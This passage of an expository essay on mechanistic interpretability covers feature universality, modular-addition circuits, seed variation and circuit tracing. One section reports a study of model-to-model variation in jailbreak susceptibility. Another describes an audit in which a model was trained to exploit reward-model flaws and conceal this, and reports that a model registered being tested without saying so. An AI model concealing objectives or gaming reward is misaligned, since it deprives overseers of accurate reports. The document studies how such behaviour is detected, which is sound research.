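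They called this evidence anecdotal. Two units can respond to the same photographs while detecting different things, as a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies usually would. To establish universality, someone would have to show that the same circuits, and not just correlated units, form in many networks.

If the claim were true in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it were mostly false, they would be like biologists in a world where every species had completely different cells. Olah and colleagues thought researchers would then have to study a few especially important networks and hope that these stopped changing every year. They also allowed that the truth might lie somewhere in between.

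Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, later distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. According to strong universality, networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. According to weak universality, their solutions all come from the same family, but which member a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

### Adding with waves

Researchers have tested universality most thoroughly on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks and calendars. If we number the days of the week from 0 (Sunday) to 6 (Saturday), four days after Friday (5) is Tuesday (2), because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

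A network can do this sum by comparing waves. To add *a* and *b*, it gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7)

The value of cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7) reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 7. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, the answer 2 scores cos(2π × 7/7) = 1, while the answer 3 scores cos(2π × 6/7), or about 0.62, which is the highest score any wrong answer gets.

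With larger numbers, one wave isn't enough. If the remainder is taken after dividing by 113, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could tip the balance. The network can fix this by adding waves of different frequencies, which means multiplying the angle by a whole number *k*. For Friday plus four days, the scores are:

| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
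| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer now leads by 1.6 instead of 0.38, because the waves peak together only at 2.

The network receives *a* and *b* separately, so it needs some way to get from their separate waves to a wave for their sum. School trigonometry provides one. If *A* and *B* are the angles for *a* and *b*, then

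cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method in a small transformer they had trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but could not add the others until it had gone through the data about 10,000 times. Researchers call such late success "grokking".

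The trained network used five main frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2. The network weighted them unequally, but a weighted sum of these five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs with this sum, the loss on new pairs fell to about a fifth of its previous value, so the rest of the output seems to have been mostly noise. When they removed the five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance.

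### The clock and the pizza

This method resembles turning the hand of a clock by one angle and then by another. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, therefore called it the clock algorithm. It requires the network to multiply values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which is awkward for units that only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. A transformer can do it using attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes. Zhong and colleagues wondered what a transformer would do if they fixed its attention so that it couldn't multiply in this way. They found that it used another method, which they called the pizza algorithm:

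1. Place *a* and *b* on a circle, as in the clock algorithm.
2. Take the midpoint between them. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle.
3. Work out which line the midpoint is on. It doesn't matter which side of the centre it falls on, so the network can use absolute values. Two units can calculate these, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

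Network B, which compared two switches, used the same trick. For the days of the week and a single wave, the pizza algorithm gives each answer the score

|cos(π(*a* − *b*)/7)| × cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/7)

The first factor distinguishes it from the clock. This factor is small when *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

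| Sum | Clock: right answer | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 6 + 3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

All three sums have the answer 2, but the pizza algorithm favors that answer much less strongly for the last one. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network that used remainders after dividing by 59, it got 33% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91%.

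Zhong and colleagues checked which formula fitted this network's outputs when only one circle was left. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the clock formula for 75%. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that they confirmed one step of the algorithm by running every possible input through a layer and treating the layer as a black box. The 2024 paper tries to explain how the layer performs that step.

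Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually. Networks with weak attention used the pizza algorithm, networks with strong attention used the clock algorithm, and the switch between them was fairly sharp. Wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. All of these networks had learned the task perfectly from the same kind of data, so the difference in their algorithms looked like good evidence against strong universality.

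Many of the networks used neither method cleanly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test was strict enough to reject slightly irregular circles, but some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites seven studies, including this one. Researchers tend to analyse networks with clean circles because those networks are easier to explain, which could make circles seem more common than they are.

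### Rearranging five objects

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group. Doing one rearrangement after another always has the same result as a single rearrangement, but the order usually matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai and colleagues looked for a method that would work for every group. Mathematicians can represent each operation in a group as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. Every group has a fixed list of basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations. The method turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them and compares the result with every possible answer. For modular addition, most of the irreducible representations are rotations, one for each frequency,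 which makes the clock algorithm a special case of this method.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random starts for each combination, and concluded that all the networks used this method. But the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. For the 120 rearrangements, the team trained one architecture 50 times, changing only the random start. Most runs used two representations, typically the same two, but some used different ones or more than two. These results support weak universality and count against the strong version.

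With only four runs of each combination, even a result of four out of four is reasonably compatible with only half of all such networks using the method. If 50 out of 50 networks used it, we could be 95% confident that at least 94% of all such networks do. Both calculations apply only to networks trained by the same recipe. Dashiell Stander and colleagues also disputed what the method was. They found a different mechanism in networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions.

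### One template for all of them?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock, the pizza and other reported methods are versions of a single algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

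Networks do something similar with waves. In the table for Friday plus four days, the first wave is positive only for the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the second only for 2, 5 and 6, so both are positive only for 2. Each wave narrows down the answer, however the network calculates the wave.

This account also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number it divides by, so squaring that number should just double the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found such a trend in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. The one exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no learned way of representing the numbers, which use every possible frequency (29 when dividing by 59). Adding another layer or a learned representation cuts this to a handful, and nobody knows why.

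Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong's team had published. They looked at all the units with the same frequency together instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed a disc, with over 99% of their variation in two dimensions, as expected if the network adds the two points on the circle. So the supposed clock network was adding points, like the pizza network. They got consistent results from hundreds of other networks, and concluded that the clock, as originally described, doesn't arise naturally.

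One architecture, which received the two numbers side by side, did differ. Its variation was spread equally over four dimensions in the shape of a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same kind of solution because the torus can be flattened into the disc. The difference still matters in practice, because units in disc networks respond weakly when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, whereas those in torus networks respond about equally to all pairs. Someone who wants to know which sums a network answers with the least confidence therefore needs to know which shape it has.

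Whether networks agree thus depends on the level of description:

| What we describe | Do networks that solve modular addition agree? |
|---|---|
| The task | Yes |
| The general strategy of narrowing down the answer with several waves | Yes in the networks researchers have analysed closely |
| How the two numbers are combined | It depends on the architecture |
| The number of frequencies | It depends on the architecture and the number they divide by |
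| Which frequencies | It varies with the random start |
| The individual weights | No |

In Marr's terms, the networks share a task and the outline of an algorithm, but not the algorithm's details. A researcher studying a new network trained on this task would know to look for waves, but would still have to measure their frequencies.

### Predicting the solution from the task

Researchers found these methods by examining the insides of trained networks. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) asked in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* whether they could have predicted part of the solution before training. They studied the same 120 rearrangements of five objects.

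Each of the 120 rearrangements is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps. A network that could tell only whether each input was even or odd could work out whether the answer was even or odd, but 60 answers would still be possible. It could be right no more than about one time in 60, regardless of its size or how long it was trained. Jeong and colleagues tested this by limiting ten networks to this information. Each got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, the number that follows from which pairs were in the test. So a network that solves the task must use features that distinguish all 120 rearrangements.

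The task is also symmetrical, because it stays the same if we relabel the rearrangements in certain ways. Jeong and colleagues used this symmetry to calculate the smallest sets of features that respect it and distinguish every rearrangement. They found two, each taking up 16 of the 120 available dimensions. They then trained 20 networks without restrictions. In the median network, 90.5% of the representation of the inputs, measured by the squares of its weights, lay in one of these predicted sets, compared with 13.3% in a random network.

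The prediction was imperfect. In eight of the 20 networks, the share was only between 33% and 57%, though these networks also solved the task. All 20 favoured the same one of the two sets of features, and the theory doesn't explain why. But the predicted features do matter. When Jeong and colleagues restricted a network to them from the start, it typically learned the task in 150 steps instead of 64,050.

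The limit of one in 60 is a theorem about the task, so it applies to networks that nobody has trained yet. Observing 20 networks can't guarantee that. However, the calculation works only for tasks with a known group structure, and nobody knows how to make a similar prediction for a network that learns from ordinary text or photographs.

### Do large networks converge?

For networks that do learn from text and photographs, researchers usually compare representations, the patterns of values inside a network, instead of complete algorithms. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality as they grow. Simon and colleagues report part of the evidence. Language models that predict text better have representations more similar to those of vision models, and the similarity is greater for larger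 vision models.

A vision model and a language model store their values in different ways, so nobody can compare the values directly. Huh's team mainly compared neighbours, the items that a model represents most similarly. Suppose we have 1,000 captioned photographs. For a photograph of a beagle, we find the ten other photographs that the vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, we find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly. If three of those captions belong to photographs among the first ten, the overlap is 30%, whereas chance would give about 1%. The score is the average overlap across all the photographs.

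As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, this measure checks which items are neighbours but not how far apart they are. Two networks could give every item the same ten nearest neighbours even if one placed them very close together and the other spread them out. The original hypothesis implies that the distances should match too.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found another problem. Making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even if they have nothing more in common. For example, random points in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated sets of points can score as similar on a measure that compares the whole arrangement. Higher scores in larger networks could therefore be partly due to size.

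To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that the beagle in one network might be matched with a teapot in the other. Any similarity that remains after shuffling can't come from shared content, so it shows how high a score can get by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in measures of the overall arrangement disappeared. There was still significant agreement between networks on which items were neighbours, even between vision and language, but not on the distances between those neighbours.

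*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) varied how closely two networks' similarity scores for the same pair of items had to match. Under a loose standard, larger vision models agreed more. When the scores had to be within 0.01 of each other, only about 5% of the agreement remained. Large networks seem to roughly agree on which things belong together.

### The same picture from the same noise

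Image generators provide different evidence because researchers can compare their outputs directly. A diffusion model, a common type of generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. In a 2024 experiment that Simon and colleagues describe, three generators with two different architectures turned the same noise into nearly identical pictures.

At each step, a diffusion model estimates what the picture underneath the noise looks like. For a given collection of pictures, one estimate is best on average, so networks that all come close to it will follow nearly the same path from the same noise. This is surprising at first, because two generators could produce equally good pictures overall while turning the same noise into a dog in one case and a ship in the other.

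This can't be the whole explanation. A generator that made the best possible estimates for its training pictures alone would only reproduce those pictures. To make new ones, it has to depart from those estimates, and different architectures apparently do so in similar ways. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have accurately predicted some of this behaviour by assuming that generators rely mostly on nearby parts of the picture and adapt to its shapes.

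So the generators agree on inputs that were not in their training data, whereas networks A and B disagreed when a switch was stuck halfway. But matching pictures don't show that the generators compute them in the same way, since the chess programs with and without pruning chose equally good moves in different ways.

### Circuits in language models

Even defining "the same feature" is difficult in large networks. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to break down a layer's values into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each autoencoder makes its own list. As *What, Where, and How* (2026) notes, the method doesn't identify which features on one model's list correspond to those on another's. For example, feature 212 might respond to dates in one model and to brackets in another.

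That paper studied models that write computer code and measured how much each one uses the same circuits for different programming languages. The ranking of how much the languages share was the same across the models, but the amounts differed. A researcher who had examined one model could therefore predict the ranking in another, but not the amounts.

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compared how language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. Alibaba's Qwen models had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads (separate parts of the attention mechanism) supplied the relevant information. Models from other families also did the task, but the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Someone who had studied only Qwen models might have wrongly concluded that language models in general compare numbers this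 way.

Results for vision models are more encouraging. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* trained a single tool on pairs of large vision models to find features that both use. When the researchers kept only the shared part of the circuits for recognising things such as rabbits, typically a few hundred features, both models retained 89–98% of the accuracy they had with the full circuits. The tool was built to look for shared features, and each model may also have other ways of recognising a rabbit. But the result suggests that much of what a researcher learns about one of these models would help them understand the other.

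### Why networks resemble each other

Networks could be similar because they learn from similar data. Photographs of all kinds contain edges and curves, which would explain why networks trained on objects and on places have some of the same detectors. Text has regularities too, such as word frequencies that follow a power law in many languages. If the data are responsible, findings should carry over to a new network trained on similar data, even if its architecture is different, but they would be a poor guide to a network trained on very different data, such as protein sequences.

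The data can't explain everything, though. In modular addition, every network learns from the same table of sums, yet the number of frequencies a network uses drops from 29 to a handful when the designers add a learned representation of the numbers. The way networks learn must also favour some solutions over others. Architectures that look very different may share such a bias, as the image generators seem to. But if a similarity depends on how networks learn, we can't assume it will persist if the architecture or the learning rule changes.

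These explanations are often hard to tell apart. Models in the same family tend to have both similar training data and similar architectures, so the agreement among Qwen models fits either explanation. To separate them, someone would have to train a Qwen architecture on another family's data, and another family's architecture on Qwen's data, and see which circuit each network learned. Until then, a researcher who has found the circuit in several Qwen models has good reason to look for it in the next one. But those models are no evidence about other families, just as the geologist's thousand pieces of jadeite were no evidence about nephrite.

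Finally, some of the similarity may come from the way researchers measure it. An effect of network size on the score is not evidence of what an untested network has learned. Agreement that remains after the correction supports a prediction, but only about what the measure compares. For example, we might use the neighbour scores to predict that a new vision model will represent beagles as more like other dogs than like teapots, but not how far apart it will place them or which units and weights it will use.

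## When does a particular trained network have to be examined?

Examining a particular trained network matters when the details that vary between networks also change what the network does. Networks that have learned modular addition, for example, differ in the frequencies they use, but this usually doesn't matter because they all give the right answers.

### A hundred copies of BERT

An early demonstration used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the final layer, which produces the classification.

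On new examples of the usual kind, each copy got between 83.6% and 84.8% right, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentence pairs designed to catch a shortcut. A sentence that reuses another's words often follows from it, so a network can do well just by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object swap places, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%.

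Neither the training recipe nor the standard score would have helped anyone choose the best copy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the weights of the copies that relied on shared words lie in a different valley of the loss surface from the weights of those that did better. Someone could therefore sort the copies into two groups by their weights alone, but would still need the harder test to find out which group to use.

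### The same recipe, different weaknesses

BERT is old and small, and the 100 copies shared their pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining too in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 collections of training data, they took three models pretrained from different random starts. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

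A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model won't refuse it. The team gave each model 3,212 jailbreaks, collected 20 replies to each, and measured how often the model failed to refuse. They compared these rates between models, prompt by prompt, after correcting for chance variation in the replies.

| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run and the data | 0.984 |
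| The data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run made much more difference than also changing the data. Even the correlation of 0.779 overstates how much unrelated models have in common, because nearly all models refuse the plainest requests and comply with the most strongly disguised ones.

Repeating a network's training from the same starting weights can in principle reproduce the network, but in practice it may not. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more on their own machines, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models with different random starts are. Graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and tiny differences like these can grow during training. So even someone who knows the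 starting weights and the full training procedure may have to examine the network that training produced.

The recipe is still informative about how often a model gives in to attacks. The data accounted for about 49% of the variation in that rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though these figures are very uncertain. The prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model pretrained on the same data. But of 91 ways to disguise a request, the most effective one was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. A developer who tests a new model only against the old model's worst weakness could easily miss the worst weakness of the new one.

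Other comparisons of training runs have found much more agreement. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and reports that training followed a very consistent course apart from a few outliers. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three runs on 34 points of grammar under 96 training set-ups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst run was 0.02, though it exceeded 0.16 in a tenth of cases. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure inside four models trained from different starts.

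These results are consistent if runs agree on what is common in their data and differ on what is rare. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to the next word and found that models agreed more on frequent words than on infrequent ones. Larger models also converged again late in training, while the smallest never did. Differences between runs might therefore matter less in today's biggest models, but Chang's models had at most a billion parameters, too few to settle the question.

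We can detect many of these differences from the outside. Chang and colleagues identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from with 98% accuracy, using its replies to 50 prompts. Looking inside the network becomes more useful when nobody knows what to test for, or when a model may behave differently in a test than in real use.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have developed a way to follow how a language model arrives at a single answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the steps:

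1. Train a substitute for some of the network's units. One unit usually responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a much larger set of features to produce the same outputs with only a few active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, they used up to 30 million.
2. Choose a prompt. Copy the network's attention patterns for that prompt, and add corrections so that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original.
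3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activity times the weight between them. A feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. Discard the features that have little effect, and group those with similar meanings.
4. Go back to the original network, suppress or replace a group of features, and check that the output changes as the diagram predicts.

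The last step is essential because the corrections guarantee that the outputs match, so a match is no evidence that the two networks work in the same way. Without corrections, the best substitute for a smaller test network chose the same next token only half the time. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, an outside replication, reports 59% for its own substitute.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas before it produced "Austin". When they replaced these features with ones for California, it produced "Sacramento" instead. The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although the diagram also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

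Researchers also looked at how a language model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was about 92. Another looked up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. Someone who had studied modular addition might have looked for the second path, which finds a remainder after dividing by 10, but would have had no reason to expect the first. Asking the model wouldn't have revealed it either, because the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schoolchildren learn to do.

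Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and it can't explain why the model's attention goes where it does. The published cases are successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist in this model but not how common they are.

### Why 9.11 came out larger than 9.9

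In 2024 people noticed that many chatbots said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. People proposed several explanations, and most sounded plausible before anyone checked them against a particular network.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake of judging 9.11 larger than 9.9 to the way models split text into tokens. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9", and 11 is larger than 9. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent a number digit by digit instead of by its overall size. This fits many arithmetic mistakes, in which one digit is wrong and the others are right. But digit-by-digit representation can't fully explain the 9.11 mistake, because comparing the two numbers digit by digit from the left gives the right answer.

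In 2024, the research organisation Transluce reported a possible reason why Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, sometimes judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Some units that were active during such comparisons also responded to Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. The model compared numbers more accurately when the researchers switched those units off.

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that the same model's mistake depended on the layout of the prompt. The model always said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8 when the prompt labelled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:", and never did when the question simply ended with "Answer:". The numbers were the same in both layouts, so their tokens can't explain the difference. The model also ranked 8.7 above 8.12 in both layouts, although 12 is larger than 7.

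Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in the tenth layer from a run that worked into one that failed. This corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction caused the mistake, which is good evidence about where the two runs diverge for this pair of numbers. The paper's broader claims are less well supported. The mistake appeared in only two of the five pairs Sandoval tried, and the repair failed on one of those two, 10.9 and 10.11. Repeating a successful repair 1,000 times added little evidence, because Sandoval had turned off the randomness in the model's answers.

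The paper also reports that any eight of the even-numbered heads in that layer were enough for the repair, while the odd-numbered ones were useless. But the numbering of heads is arbitrary. We could swap heads 4 and 5 in this model, along with their weights, without changing any output. So even if the pattern is real here, we have no reason to expect it in another network.

A network can give a wrong answer even when the right one can be read from its internal values. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as an ordinary decimal and a power of ten. The models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet a simple formula applied to their internal values identified the larger number much more reliably. The answers alone could not have shown whether the models had failed to compare the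 numbers or had compared them and failed to use the result.

### A model with a hidden objective

The mistake about 9.11 was obvious to anyone who asked. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, examines whether investigators can find a problem that a model has learned to conceal.

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating people's ratings. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents that attributed 52 flaws to such reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes with chocolate in them, however unsuitable, and low scores to advice to see a doctor. After training a language model on these documents, the team rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for hiding that it did so. The model also exploited the other five, so a list of the behaviours rewarded in training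 would not have covered everything it did.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had the model's weights and training data discovered its objective, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search for training documents with similar meanings would have worked too. The exercise is therefore better evidence for the value of reading the training data than for the value of looking inside the network. It was also easier than a real audit might be, because the fictional documents stated the flaws outright.

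By 2026, investigators could solve the puzzle without the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the network they want to study. One learns to turn the network's internal values at a given moment into a short text, and the other learns to reconstruct the values from the text alone. A text that leaves out something important produces a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative texts. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the values.

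When AI agents used this method on a model trained like Marks's, some of the texts described its odd behaviour as exploiting known flaws in reward models. The agents could then identify the objective, which they could not reliably do with sparse autoencoders. But texts from a later layer mentioned individual flaws but never the idea that connected them, so an auditor who had chosen that layer might have missed the objective.

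Anthropic also used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts showed that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The researchers might have predicted from a general theory of training that bad data would cause strange behaviour, but they still had to find these examples.

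The texts also suggested that the model often registered that it was being tested. On ten of 16 evaluations, this appeared in the texts for more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote anything similar itself. Nobody can check such readings directly, but they became more or less frequent, as expected, when the researchers altered the prompts or the model's internal values. The texts do contain invented details. For example, one might name a historical source that the prompt never mentioned but get the period right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust recurring themes more than single statements, and use other methods to confirm their findings.

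Other hidden problems may be harder to find than the one in a single audited model, so researchers have begun to build larger collections of models to practise on. Anthropic's *AuditBench* has 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to disclose it.

### Several explanations of one network

Examining a network may produce more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network on the same task as networks A and B, detecting when exactly one of two switches is on. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible explanation of certain kinds.

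They first looked for parts of the network that gave all the right answers on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in them as a simple logical step, such as "both are on" or "at least one is on". Each part had an average of about 536 interpretations that fitted its units' values, or more than 45,000 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that matched its steps. A match had to hold even when they changed the units' values. Many algorithms can tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. One checks that at least one switch is on and that they aren't both on, while another checks each switch to see whether it is the only one on. The researchers tried just two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

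When the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. But no network had exactly one interpretation.

How much this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. If two explanations of a network make the same predictions for every input and every change to its units, it makes no practical difference which one researchers choose. If the predictions differ somewhere, researchers can run the network to see which is right. But nobody can list all the rival explanations of a large network, so researchers may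 not know which experiment would separate them. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for the whole network and justify anything it leaves out. That would exclude many of the 85 parts, since each leaves out some units that the full network uses.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether researchers should expect a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may find one feature or several narrower ones in its place, and many researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists don't look for the one true level of an organism. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a single event when they describe a circuit and as a whole mechanism when they describe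 ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network for a given purpose.

This is a good answer to the worry about broad and narrow features, because both can be real, as "dog" and "beagle" are. It doesn't resolve the problem of the 45,000 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the level of detail in advance, and the interpretations still contradicted each other about what the same units were doing.

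### What does safety require?

People who agree on most of this evidence draw different conclusions about how to make AI safe. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that it was unacceptable to know so little about how such powerful systems work. He wanted something like a medical scan to reveal whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power, and he hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models. The audits of 2025 and 2026 show progress towards that, but they found only one planted objective and some specific faults, and inspectors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong layer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several.

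Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the same year that trying to explain AI through its smallest mechanisms is misguided. They said that complex systems such as the weather can't be explained that way, and that researchers should begin with the patterns, spread over many units, that correspond to concepts like honesty. Williams and colleagues reply that the charge of reductionism is mistaken, because mechanisms exist at many levels and the higher ones are no less real. This is a fair defence of the idea of mechanistic interpretability, but it doesn't answer the complaint that researchers have spent too much effort on the lower levels. Whichever level they study, researchers have to examine the particular network, since a pattern that represents honesty in one may not do so in another.

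Nanda's own team announced in 2025 that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and work on more immediate problems instead. As *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes the approach, researchers first explain how a project would help advanced AI go well. They then choose an intermediate goal and measure their progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems that stand in for the real one. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, including Nanda, compared eight methods on seven such tasks about the reasoning that models write down. No method was best on every task, which supports testing a method before relying on it. But a proxy task needs a known answer, and the most serious problem may be one that nobody has thought to turn into a task. Nobody set out to look for translated prompts in Claude's training data, for example. The approach does leave room for projects that begin with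 curiosity.

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't reveal how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this functional understanding. They recommend that researchers combine many methods, as biologists do to work out how an organism functions. If they are right, circuit tracing isn't enough, because it explains one answer at a time. But nobody has a functional understanding of any large language model, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such a network has a description short enough for people to grasp. Requiring full understanding would rule out every large model now in use. Some people would accept that, while others would settle for knowing enough about the behaviour that worries them.

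Some researchers prefer to start with a theory, so that people know what to look for before they examine a network. Proponents of learning mechanics, for instance, hope it will show when interpretability's assumptions hold. Theory can also rule things out for every network at once, as the calculation for the 120 rearrangements did. However, one training recipe produces models with different weaknesses. A theory of the recipe might predict how much the models will vary, but someone would still have to find out which weaknesses a given model has.

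### Budgets, training runs and approval

A company planning to train a model can rely on general principles for several decisions. It can use scaling laws to divide its budget between a larger network and more data, and it can carry over a learning rate from a small network to a large one. It can also expect training to go much as it did in earlier runs. These decisions rely on average behavior, and the company makes them before there is a trained network to examine. Once training begins, engineers still have to watch it, because *PolyPythias* found outliers even among runs that differed only in their random start.

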